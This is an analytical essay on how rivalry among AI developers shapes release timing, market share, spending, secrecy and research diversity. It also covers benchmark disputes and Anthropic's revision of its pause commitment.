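Counting from its fourth week on sale, the median frontier version lost half its share of marketplace revenue within twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Its revenue in dollars fell much less, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. Measured against the slower growth of the largest developers' total revenue, the fall would be 67 to 78 per cent.

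### Who takes the lost sales?

Zhang and colleagues model buyers who compare every version on offer and tend to choose the more capable. If versions cost the same and are otherwise alike, the share of version *i* is

*s*ᵢ = e^(θ*k*ᵢ) / Σₘ e^(θ*k*ₘ)

where *k* is capability in standard deviations and the sum covers all the alternatives. They estimate θ at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation better than another sells about fifteen times as much. The best available model improves by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. A version with a small share should therefore lose about 94 per cent of it in a year, which is close to what happened. A developer with 27 per cent of the market that stopped releasing models would lose almost nine-tenths of its share in a year if its rivals kept going.

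To find out who gained the sales, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least six months old with unchanged prices as a baseline. They assumed that buyers' liking for these versions stayed constant, so any fall in the versions' combined share measured how much the alternatives had improved. Newer models from rivals accounted for 84 per cent of what a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer models accounted for 14 per cent, or about a third if buyers prefer to stay with one company. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. The 84 per cent figure is based on only 28 versions, and a different definition of "frontier" lowers it to 68 per cent.

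A version's share fell by about 23 per cent in the four weeks after a comparable rival release and by 21 per cent in the rare four-week periods without one, so the timing of the declines is weak evidence that rivals caused them. Comparable releases come more than once every two weeks, and buyers take weeks to switch, so the effects of different launches overlap. The case for rivals as the cause therefore depends on who gained the sales.

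OpenRouter is also an unusually competitive part of the market. Programming accounts for half of its classified traffic, and a frontier version's share of programming use halves in nine weeks. In role-play, the share takes about seven months to halve, and in translation it does not decline. The marketplace leaves out large firms with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and consumer products such as ChatGPT, where the developer usually moves everyone to the new model. The twelve-week figure therefore describes customers who can easily leave, though these are also the customers a rival has the best chance of winning.

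### When should a developer release?

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues use their estimates to analyse competition between two equal developers. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or keeps selling its current one. Getting ahead is unusually profitable. In a market of three equal firms with 27 per cent each, a firm that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead raises its share to 46 per cent, while a firm that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 per cent. At the measured rate of improvement, 0.3 standard deviations is about three and a half months of progress.

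The table gives the number of releases per developer per year. The cartel maximises the two firms' joint profit, while the planner also counts the benefit to buyers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Two rivals | Cartel | Planner | Typical wait after a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 | 1 month |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 months |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 6 months |
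| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 5 months |

In the model, rivalry raises the number of releases by half when they are cheap and by about a tenth when they are expensive. At costs between 1 and 3 per cent, the model has no stable pattern of the kind Zhang and colleagues looked for. The planner would release even more often than the rivals do, but this calculation leaves out harm from accidents or misuse.

In this model, the research frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. The model can therefore explain why competing firms offer their existing technology sooner, but not whether competition speeds up invention.

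### Do releases cluster?

Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks for which Zhang and colleagues had archived data. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in that period, at a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. Anthropic therefore appears to have been responding to its competitors.

The other 22 releases fell within about 118 weeks, counting two weeks missing from the data, or one every 5.4 weeks. If they were scattered at random, the median time since the latest one would be 5.4 × ln 2, or 3.7 weeks, and an Anthropic release would have a 17 per cent chance of coming within a week after a rival's. A median of one week most likely means that at least five of the eight Anthropic releases came that soon, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times.

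But the data are weekly, so a release "one week" after another could have come up to 13 days later. Allowing for this raises the chance for each release to 31 per cent, and the chance of at least five out of eight to 7 per cent. The expected gap would be even shorter if developers also released more models later in the period. If 18 of the 22 rival releases came in the second half, for example, the median gap for an Anthropic release in that half would be 2.3 weeks.

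The result also depends on which releases one counts. If they include every comparable rival model, not just frontier ones, a one-week gap is ordinary.

Eight cases make deliberate timing plausible but don't establish it. Releases could also cluster because new chips reach several developers at about the same time, new training methods can spread among them within months, and developers avoid launching during the Christmas holidays. Rivals could also have rushed to release their models just before Anthropic's, which would mean they were reacting to Anthropic. If Anthropic did respond to a rival within a week, it must already have had the model. A better test would compare the gaps before and after each release for every developer, then check them against the dates in internal plans.

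### What companies did after a rival's success

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The company let anyone download and reuse the model, and charged about a tenth of established developers' prices. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. Sam Altman called the new competition "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

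That is unusually direct evidence of an intention to change release dates, but OpenAI's next release came out on schedule. OpenAI launched its small reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, and Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would arrive in a couple of weeks. DeepSeek may still have brought other launches forward.

Other developers did not rush to cut prices either. Zhang and colleagues found 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter in the eight weeks after R1's release, and five of those were DeepSeek's own. Developers mostly compete by offering a better model for the same money. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen by about 71 per cent a year, almost entirely through new models.

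DeepSeek probably had more influence on what rivals could gain by withholding models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that R1's open release shortened any advantage an American laboratory could get from keeping a similar model to itself. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the best freely downloadable model was 0.76 standard deviations behind the frontier at the start of their archived data and 0.39 behind at the end. This is equivalent to the lag shrinking from about nine months to four and a half.

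Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Information* reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and to postpone work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week.

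Simo had an interest in making the company look calm, but nobody could have trained such a model in ten days. The alarm could have moved the release by a few weeks at most. Its effect on direction is easier to see, because OpenAI delayed products that might have brought in money so that it could work on the one Google threatened. Its willingness to delay that possible revenue is also better evidence of fear than a speech about competition would be.

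Delays can also make a developer's releases look like responses to a rival. According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, analysts asked in July 2026 why Google's next Gemini model was late, and Sundar Pichai admitted that Google needed to catch up in coding. If a developer misses its summer release date and finishes several models in October, the models will come out close together even if its managers ignore competitors.

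Executives talk as though a few weeks' delay matters. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He was arguing against rules that would affect his own company. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a firm with 27 per cent of the market would drop to about 23 per cent if it fell a month behind. That is a large loss, but the firm could recover it with its next good model.

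### Why the largest companies spend so much

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of it goes on data centres and the equipment inside them.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
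| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |

The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent over the past year and was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.

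Technology company leaders have often said that spending too little on AI would be worse than spending too much. Pichai told analysts in 2024 that failing to invest "to be in the front" had a much greater downside than overinvesting, NZ Herald reports. Alphabet was then spending $13 billion a quarter, one-fourth of what it spends now. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion" dollars would be unfortunate, but that spending too little was riskier (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Meta would be "out of position", he said, if it built too slowly and another company reached superintelligence first, according to Windows Central.

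A manager who fears rivals would make these remarks, but so would one who has to justify enormous spending to shareholders. Dario Amodei's comment of December 2025 is better evidence. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* reports his warning that companies may overextend themselves, partly because competition with one another and with authoritarian countries creates "a lot of pressure to push things". He included his own company in the warning, and an executive who needs investors' money gains little by telling them that rivalry may lead him to overspend.

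Spending too little can be the bigger mistake even for a company without competitors. Pichai has also said that data centres last a long time and have many other uses, so a company that builds too many can find work for them. They also take years to build, and Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, told an audience in October that "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Rivalry makes building too slowly riskier, because customers who would have to wait for a monopolist may go to a competitor instead.

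Customers' orders explain much of the growth in spending. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed an 82 per cent rise in Google's cloud revenue to strong demand for AI, and in the next quarter that revenue more than doubled. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Microsoft cut $5 billion from its spending plan for the year because suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its budget grew more slowly than the others' at least partly because it couldn't get all the capacity it wanted, so the table is a poor guide to how much each company fears its rivals.

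Meta offers the best evidence that fear drives spending, because it has no cloud business comparable to those of the other three. Since January, it has raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $115 billion to $135 billion. It told investors in October that its AI, Muse, was very expensive to run and would become profitable once it was more than ten times cheaper and had enough revenue. Meta can also use the machines for advertising, but paying customers can't account for its spending as they can for Microsoft's.

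Some of the demand for cloud companies' services comes from rivalry, because their customers include AI developers that are racing one another. If Anthropic rents more chips from Amazon because it is worried about OpenAI, Amazon's accounts will record the spending as ordinary customer demand.

### A new laboratory and very expensive recruits

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and five years after he left OpenAI's board. That same month he signed a public call to pause the training of more powerful models. In July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. The same reasoning had led to the founding of OpenAI, and Musk now used it to justify competing with OpenAI.

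His fear may have been sincere, but after years of quarrelling over control he also had personal reasons to want his own laboratory. Either way, xAI became a serious competitor. It released its first model, Grok-1, that November. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors among xAI's achievements, and by July 2025 the company had carried out the largest training run then known. Other developers would have bought many of those chips if xAI had not, so its purchases left them with less computing, though the loss was smaller than xAI's size suggests.

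xAI was one of many. The same paper dates Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI to the years 2021 to 2023 as well. This is a cluster of founders as well as of firms, and some of them had started before ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake.

Meta tried to catch up by hiring. In June 2025 it agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, in a deal that brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta (Fortune, 2025). Meta's new superintelligence laboratory also made offers worth millions of dollars (Fortune, 2025). *The New York Times* reported one of about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old researcher, nearly six times what Google had paid for Hinton's whole company in 2012. Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had a reason to make his competitor look desperate.

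OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was "recalibrating comp" in response, according to *Wired*, so the bidding raised pay even for people who stayed. As in 2013, it mostly moved researchers between employers. It could have sped up the field if Meta gave those researchers chips they had lacked, or if they told their new colleagues what their former colleagues had learned. Sharing that knowledge matters more than it did in 2013, because companies have stopped publishing much of what they learn.

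### Does secrecy slow the field?

OpenAI described GPT-3's size, data and training in detail in 2020. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave none of these details, because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such systems. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. He was probably telling the truth, since the opposite answer would have made OpenAI look better.

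*The Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to hold back their work until the company had turned it into products. Dean's instruction came within three months of ChatGPT's release, which fits the theory that scientists publish less as profit replaces credit as the motive for research. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategically important to generative AI, and that researchers found it harder to get approval to publish. The company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

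Secrecy makes laboratories repeat one another's work. Suppose a new system requires two discoveries, one after the other, and each of three laboratories makes the next discovery at an average rate of 0.5 a year. If they publish at once, each discovery takes eight months on average, so both take 16 months. If they keep their results secret, each laboratory has to make both discoveries itself, and the first to finish takes 23 months on average.

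But the hope of a private lead may also make laboratories try harder. In this example, secrecy brings the system sooner if it raises each laboratory's rate by more than 44 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which that incentive is strong. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by doing more research, and all would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real publication has a weaker effect, because laboratories publish late and withhold some of their work. The result also depends on the model's assumption that racing laboratories put half their computing into research.

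The best evidence on how long secrets last comes from reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a description of how it was trained. OpenAI's announcement had shown that the technique worked, and that seems to have been enough for a well-run competitor with less money to build a reasoning model of its own.

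Other leads last somewhat longer. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 cases in which a developer's new model improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. Rivals close most of the gap within a year by hiring people who know the secret, working it out themselves or finding an alternative.

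Among the leading companies, secrecy probably delays the spread of any one idea by months rather than years, and greater effort may make up some of that time. Universities and small firms fall further behind because they can't afford to rediscover by experiment what a large laboratory already knows. Secrecy would delay everyone most when nobody else was close to having the idea. OpenAI could build GPT on the transformer because Google had published it. Under a rule like the one Dean announced in 2023, Google might have kept the design to itself until it was ready to use it in a product, and OpenAI would have had to start with a worse one.

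## Has competition narrowed what researchers work on?

Secrecy limits which ideas a laboratory can borrow. Competition can also affect which ideas its researchers try, because for almost forty years AI researchers have competed largely for the best score on shared tests.

### How funders turned AI into a contest

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace these tests, or benchmarks, to a government agency's frustration with its grants. They interviewed 45 people, including some who had introduced the tests, and measured how often each of the main methods came up in 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

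Until the 1980s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave a few leading groups large grants and asked for little in return. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after AI failed to do what its promoters had promised.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would run its program on new recordings, and the team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, compared hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, then won easily the next year against a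 larger field.

Contests made the field more open at first by giving an unfashionable method a fair test. In the 1990s and 2000s, support vector machines, decision trees, neural networks and several other methods each had supporters, and none was far ahead on accuracy. Editors and theorists also cared about qualities besides accuracy. One common graph plotted a program's accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to build programs that learned from little data.

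After the ImageNet result of 2012, papers on neural networks multiplied, while the number of papers on other methods stayed about the same even though the field was growing fast. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture. Bigger networks reliably got better scores, and only a few companies could afford the biggest. A scientist at Apple told them that a real intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable, whereas with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

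The interviews are good evidence of how researchers saw their incentives. The paper counts are weaker evidence that competition caused the change, because they would look the same if researchers had just adopted a better tool. "Neural networks" is also a broad category that includes programs that translate text, play Go or predict protein shapes.

### From a ranking to a choice of problem

Suppose the leading method scores 60 on a public test and improves by two points a year. A newer method scores 45 but improves by five points a year, so it will draw level in five years and lead by 95 to 80 after ten. Researchers who work on the leading method can report a new record every year, while those who choose the newer one will have no record for five years. A doctoral student has about that long to finish a degree, and a company planning a launch next spring has much less time. Both have good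 reason to choose the leading method even if they know the newer one will overtake it.

Koch and Peterson similarly write that when journals and conferences expect a record score, the safest plan is to slightly modify the method that holds the record. The people who write the benchmarks also influence which problems others work on. At first these were DARPA's managers, but Koch and Peterson found in earlier work that companies and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks in common use.

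When the best systems perform almost equally well, a team may gain more by choosing carefully among versions of its own system than by having a new idea. Two disputes over rankings show how far some teams took this practice.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

By early 2015 only fractions of a percentage point separated the leading teams on ImageNet. Microsoft had reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent and Google 4.82. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) then reported 4.58 per cent for Baidu in *Deep Image*. They used a purpose-built supercomputer with 144 graphics processors and combined six networks, which they trained on pictures with altered colours, darkened edges and distorted shapes.

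ImageNet's organisers kept the answers to the test pictures secret and let each team submit results only twice a week. According to a notice from ImageNet (2015), Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions. The team submitted more than 40 times in one five-day period in March.

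Extra submissions help because some of the difference between similar systems is luck. The test had 100,000 pictures, so for a system with a true error rate of 4.58 per cent, chance would typically move the score by about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good systems whose mistakes were unrelated, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 points, three-quarters of Baidu's lead over Google. Baidu's systems probably made many of the same mistakes, which would reduce this advantage, but the team could have added to it by using the scores to decide what to try next. Luck can't explain most of the improvement on the previous year's winning score of 6.66 per cent.

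The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. According to the South China Morning Post, Baidu later dismissed a team leader whom it accused of telling junior engineers to exceed the limit. This account protects the company by blaming one person, so it is poor evidence of whether personal ambition or pressure from above was responsible. In either case, engineers spent months competing for a quarter of a percentage point.

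### Private tests on a chatbot ranking

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, so that a model with score *s*₁ should beat one with score *s*₂ with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*s*₂ − *s*₁)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time. Companies care about small leads. In November 2024 Google took first place on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st.

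Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, so the best of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high by luck. A 20-point lead is enough to change a model's rank, but it normally corresponds to winning only 53 per cent of the time.

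Arena, which runs the site, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, that any developer could test privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this disappears as new votes come in. It also dismissed a simulation by Singh and colleagues that gave much larger gains, because the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. This criticism is fair, and the paper itself gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Still, Arena promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

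Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena needs the large developers to take part. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response avoided the issue of developers picking their best private score. However, if the versions really differ in quality, picking the best one is ordinary product development.

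In another of the paper's experiments, which has more to do with the direction of research, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer can therefore climb such a ranking without making its model much more capable in general. Arena objects that the test has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the real site might be smaller. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which would make it easier for them than for a university to climb the ranking this way.

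### Do companies study fewer topics?

Anecdotes about rankings can't establish whether the field as a whole has narrowed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020, tried to measure it using a public archive of preprints. They sorted the words in the abstracts of AI papers into more than 550 topics and calculated how diverse the mixture was each year. One of their three measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is

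*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ·*p*ᵢ·*p*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two different topics, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If half the papers are about speech and half about robots, and the distance between these topics is 1, *D* is 0.5. If the split is 90 to 10, *D* falls to 0.18. If the papers are split evenly between two topics only 0.2 apart, such as two kinds of image recognition, *D* is 0.1.

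Diversity rose strongly after 2012 on both this index and a simpler measure of how evenly papers were spread over topics, then stagnated from 2017 to 2020. A third measure, which ignores the size of each topic, rose earlier and levelled off. By these figures, AI research was more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, even as neural networks became the dominant method. This was possible because researchers could use them for speech, medical scans and robots alike.

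Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found a different pattern in 494,311 journal and conference papers. They sorted the papers into 150 topics and found that inequality between topics fell from 1990 until about 2012, then rose. Their collection covers the long run better, since 94 per cent of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues studied date from after 2012. But some of the 150 topics are methods, such as convolutional networks and fuzzy logic, so the success of deep learning would raise inequality even if researchers applied it to a wider range of problems. Their data end in 2021, and neither study covers the period after ChatGPT's release. Companies have become more secretive since then, so later papers would give a less complete picture of their work.

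Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, with and without company authors. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on language, vision, advertising, recommendations and hardware for deep learning. Universities did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues estimated the effect of being a company on research diversity in nine ways for 188 of the most active organisations, adjusting for the year and the number of papers. Eight of the estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations. The four universities don't sell AI products, so competition for credit may matter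 as much as competition for customers. They also work closely with companies, which makes the two kinds of competition hard to separate.

Companies took part in less than a fifth of the papers, too few to narrow the field much by themselves, but they could have more effect by influencing other researchers. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic and date. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) later found a similar citation gap in generative AI between five leading companies and six American universities. Company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent, after adjustment for topic.

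Other recent papers disagree about whether this division is harmful. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) argues that companies are steering research toward a few themes, but it relies partly on Klinger and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes the two sides as complementary, with universities working on efficiency, robustness and theory while companies concentrate on applications. Universities need money to fill the gaps, however, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google has spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI.

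### Why a promising alternative may go short of researchers

In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2012) gives a theory of how a market could neglect alternatives even if everyone in it is well informed. In his model, a scientist divides a year between two technologies. Customers use the first one now. The second is useless today but will replace the first next year with probability *p*. Whichever one the scientist improves, with probability *v* somebody else will produce a still better version before next year, and the scientist then earns nothing more from it.

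Let *h*(*x*) be the chance of success after spending a share *x* of the time on a technology. If each success raises quality by a fraction *λ*, the scientist expects to earn

(1 + *λ*)·{*h*(*x*)·[1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)] + *h*(1 − *x*)·*p*(1 − *v*)}

where *x* is the share spent on the current technology. An improvement to the current technology pays immediately and perhaps again next year. An improvement to the alternative pays only if customers switch to it and nobody has overtaken the scientist first. Society, however, still benefits when somebody else builds on the scientist's work.

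Suppose that *h*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, that *p* is 50 per cent and that each success raises quality by 20 per cent. The best division of time is then:

| Chance that somebody overtakes the invention (*v*) | Time on the alternative if the scientist maximises earnings | Time on the alternative that is best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12% |

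The faster rivals improve on one another's work, the less anyone gains by preparing for a later change. This plausibly describes AI companies, whose best models can lose half their market share on OpenRouter within twelve weeks. It fits academics less well, because the first person to publish an idea can keep the credit after others improve it. Acemoglu also expects people with unusual tastes or beliefs to correct part of the problem. Hinton was such a person when he kept working on neural networks in the 1990s.

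Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, doubts that researchers avoid alternatives because they fear being overtaken. Kortum suspects that a new line of work more often has too few people to learn from one another, in which case the presence of competitors would attract more researchers. Kortum calls this speculative, but it fits how CIFAR's programme helped neural network research survive.

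Hardware can also favour the leading technology. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out in this way until researchers began to train them on graphics processors. In 2013 a team needed only two CPU cores and four graphics processors for a task on which Google had used 16,000 CPU cores the year before.

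Neural networks now benefit from the same effect. When Hooker was writing, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and it paid off only if customers used it for more than three years. Chipmakers competing for customers therefore had good reason to design for methods that were already popular. Hooker's example of a method this disadvantaged is the capsule network, which was designed to handle rotated objects better. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips that made other networks fast. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that produce text by diffusion, gradually refining a whole passage, because chip designers now build for transformers.

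Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. *Beyond Moore's Law* acknowledges that focusing on work that suits existing machines can speed up progress, as it did when researchers began training networks on graphics processors.

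### Perhaps they converged on what works

The simplest explanation for deep learning's popularity is that it solved problems other methods couldn't. In 2017 two researchers who had just won a prize for earlier work compared the field to alchemy, because nobody could explain why its methods succeeded. Yann LeCun replied that avoiding a working method for lack of a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the variety in university research may come from inertia or a lack of the skills and equipment to use newer methods.

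The history of neural networks is a popular but selective argument for protecting neglected ideas, because people remember the neglected method that eventually succeeded and forget the many that went nowhere. Acemoglu makes the general point in a footnote that even several cases in which more variety would, in hindsight, have produced better results do not establish that it was the better choice beforehand.

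Developers have also moved in new directions while competing fiercely. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Koch and Peterson that people would look for new directions once bigger models had "run out of steam". Reasoning models were one of these, and since 2024 developers have put much more effort into agents and mathematics. Rivalry gave them a reason to look for an advantage that a competitor couldn't match just by buying more chips.

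Companies are sometimes more willing than universities to take a speculative idea seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that all the interviewees at leading AI companies were actively considering the automation of AI research, and that their employers encouraged discussion of it. Academic interviewees described a more sceptical culture, which they attributed to decades of broken promises. This counts against the claim that companies only choose the safe option, although automated research would be very valuable to them.

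But the new directions quickly became crowded. DeepSeek followed OpenAI into reasoning models within months, and the leading developers now all build reasoning models and agents, most of which still use transformers. Rivalry seems to reward companies both for finding a new direction and for following one, so the field may look narrow at any given time even though its direction changes every few years.

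### How to tell the difference

A fair test of whether deep learning won on merit would give a neglected method as much computing and expert time as the leading one. Researchers would need to measure how quickly each method improves as its budget grows, because neural networks would have failed a single comparison of scores in 1995. If neglected methods improve faster for each extra dollar, too few people are working on them.

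Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies. If people study a wide range of topics until they move and then narrow their work, the companies are probably responsible. If they narrowed it before moving, companies may be hiring those who already work on the most promising topics. Comparing them with researchers who received similar offers but stayed at universities would help separate these explanations.

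The timing of decisions would also help show whether rivalry is responsible. Researchers who follow the evidence should abandon an approach after it gives poor results, whether they work for a university or a company. If rivalry is responsible, companies should drop work after a competitor's launch, even when that work is going well, and the companies that could lose customers to the launch should drop the most. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 fits this pattern, but the work it postponed was on products, and a company might delay products while protecting its long-term research. Internal budgets would show whether OpenAI did this, and whether the companies under the most pressure started projects that nobody else was attempting or mostly copied one another's.

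## What happened when developers tried to hold back?

Cases where developers slowed down also help show how much rivalry matters. If rivalry sets the pace of progress, a developer that pauses alone should fall behind while the others continue, and a limit that binds every developer should slow the whole field.

The simple race model gives a rough estimate of how much a pause delays a result. If one of three laboratories, each succeeding at a rate of 0.3 a year, pauses for the first three months and the others keep up their pace, the expected delay is four weeks. If all three pause, it is three months. This difference isn't evidence of motive, because it would be the same if the laboratories didn't know about one another. A developer that refuses to slow down alone but would slow down with its competitors is better evidence of rivalry, since someone who hurries only because AI might cure diseases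 has little reason to slow down in either case.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

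Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

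The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes the same argument. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". In May 2025 the company had added stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable. Anthropic therefore gave up its promise before keeping it became very expensive. The change is good evidence that the company feared being left behind, but not of how much a pause would have hurt it. Uncertainty about the thresholds would have troubled even a company without competitors.

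Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model only in certain circumstances. It roughly defines such a model as one that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
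| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead | No promised delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

If Anthropic were three months ahead, the promise in the first row would therefore buy the world less than three months.

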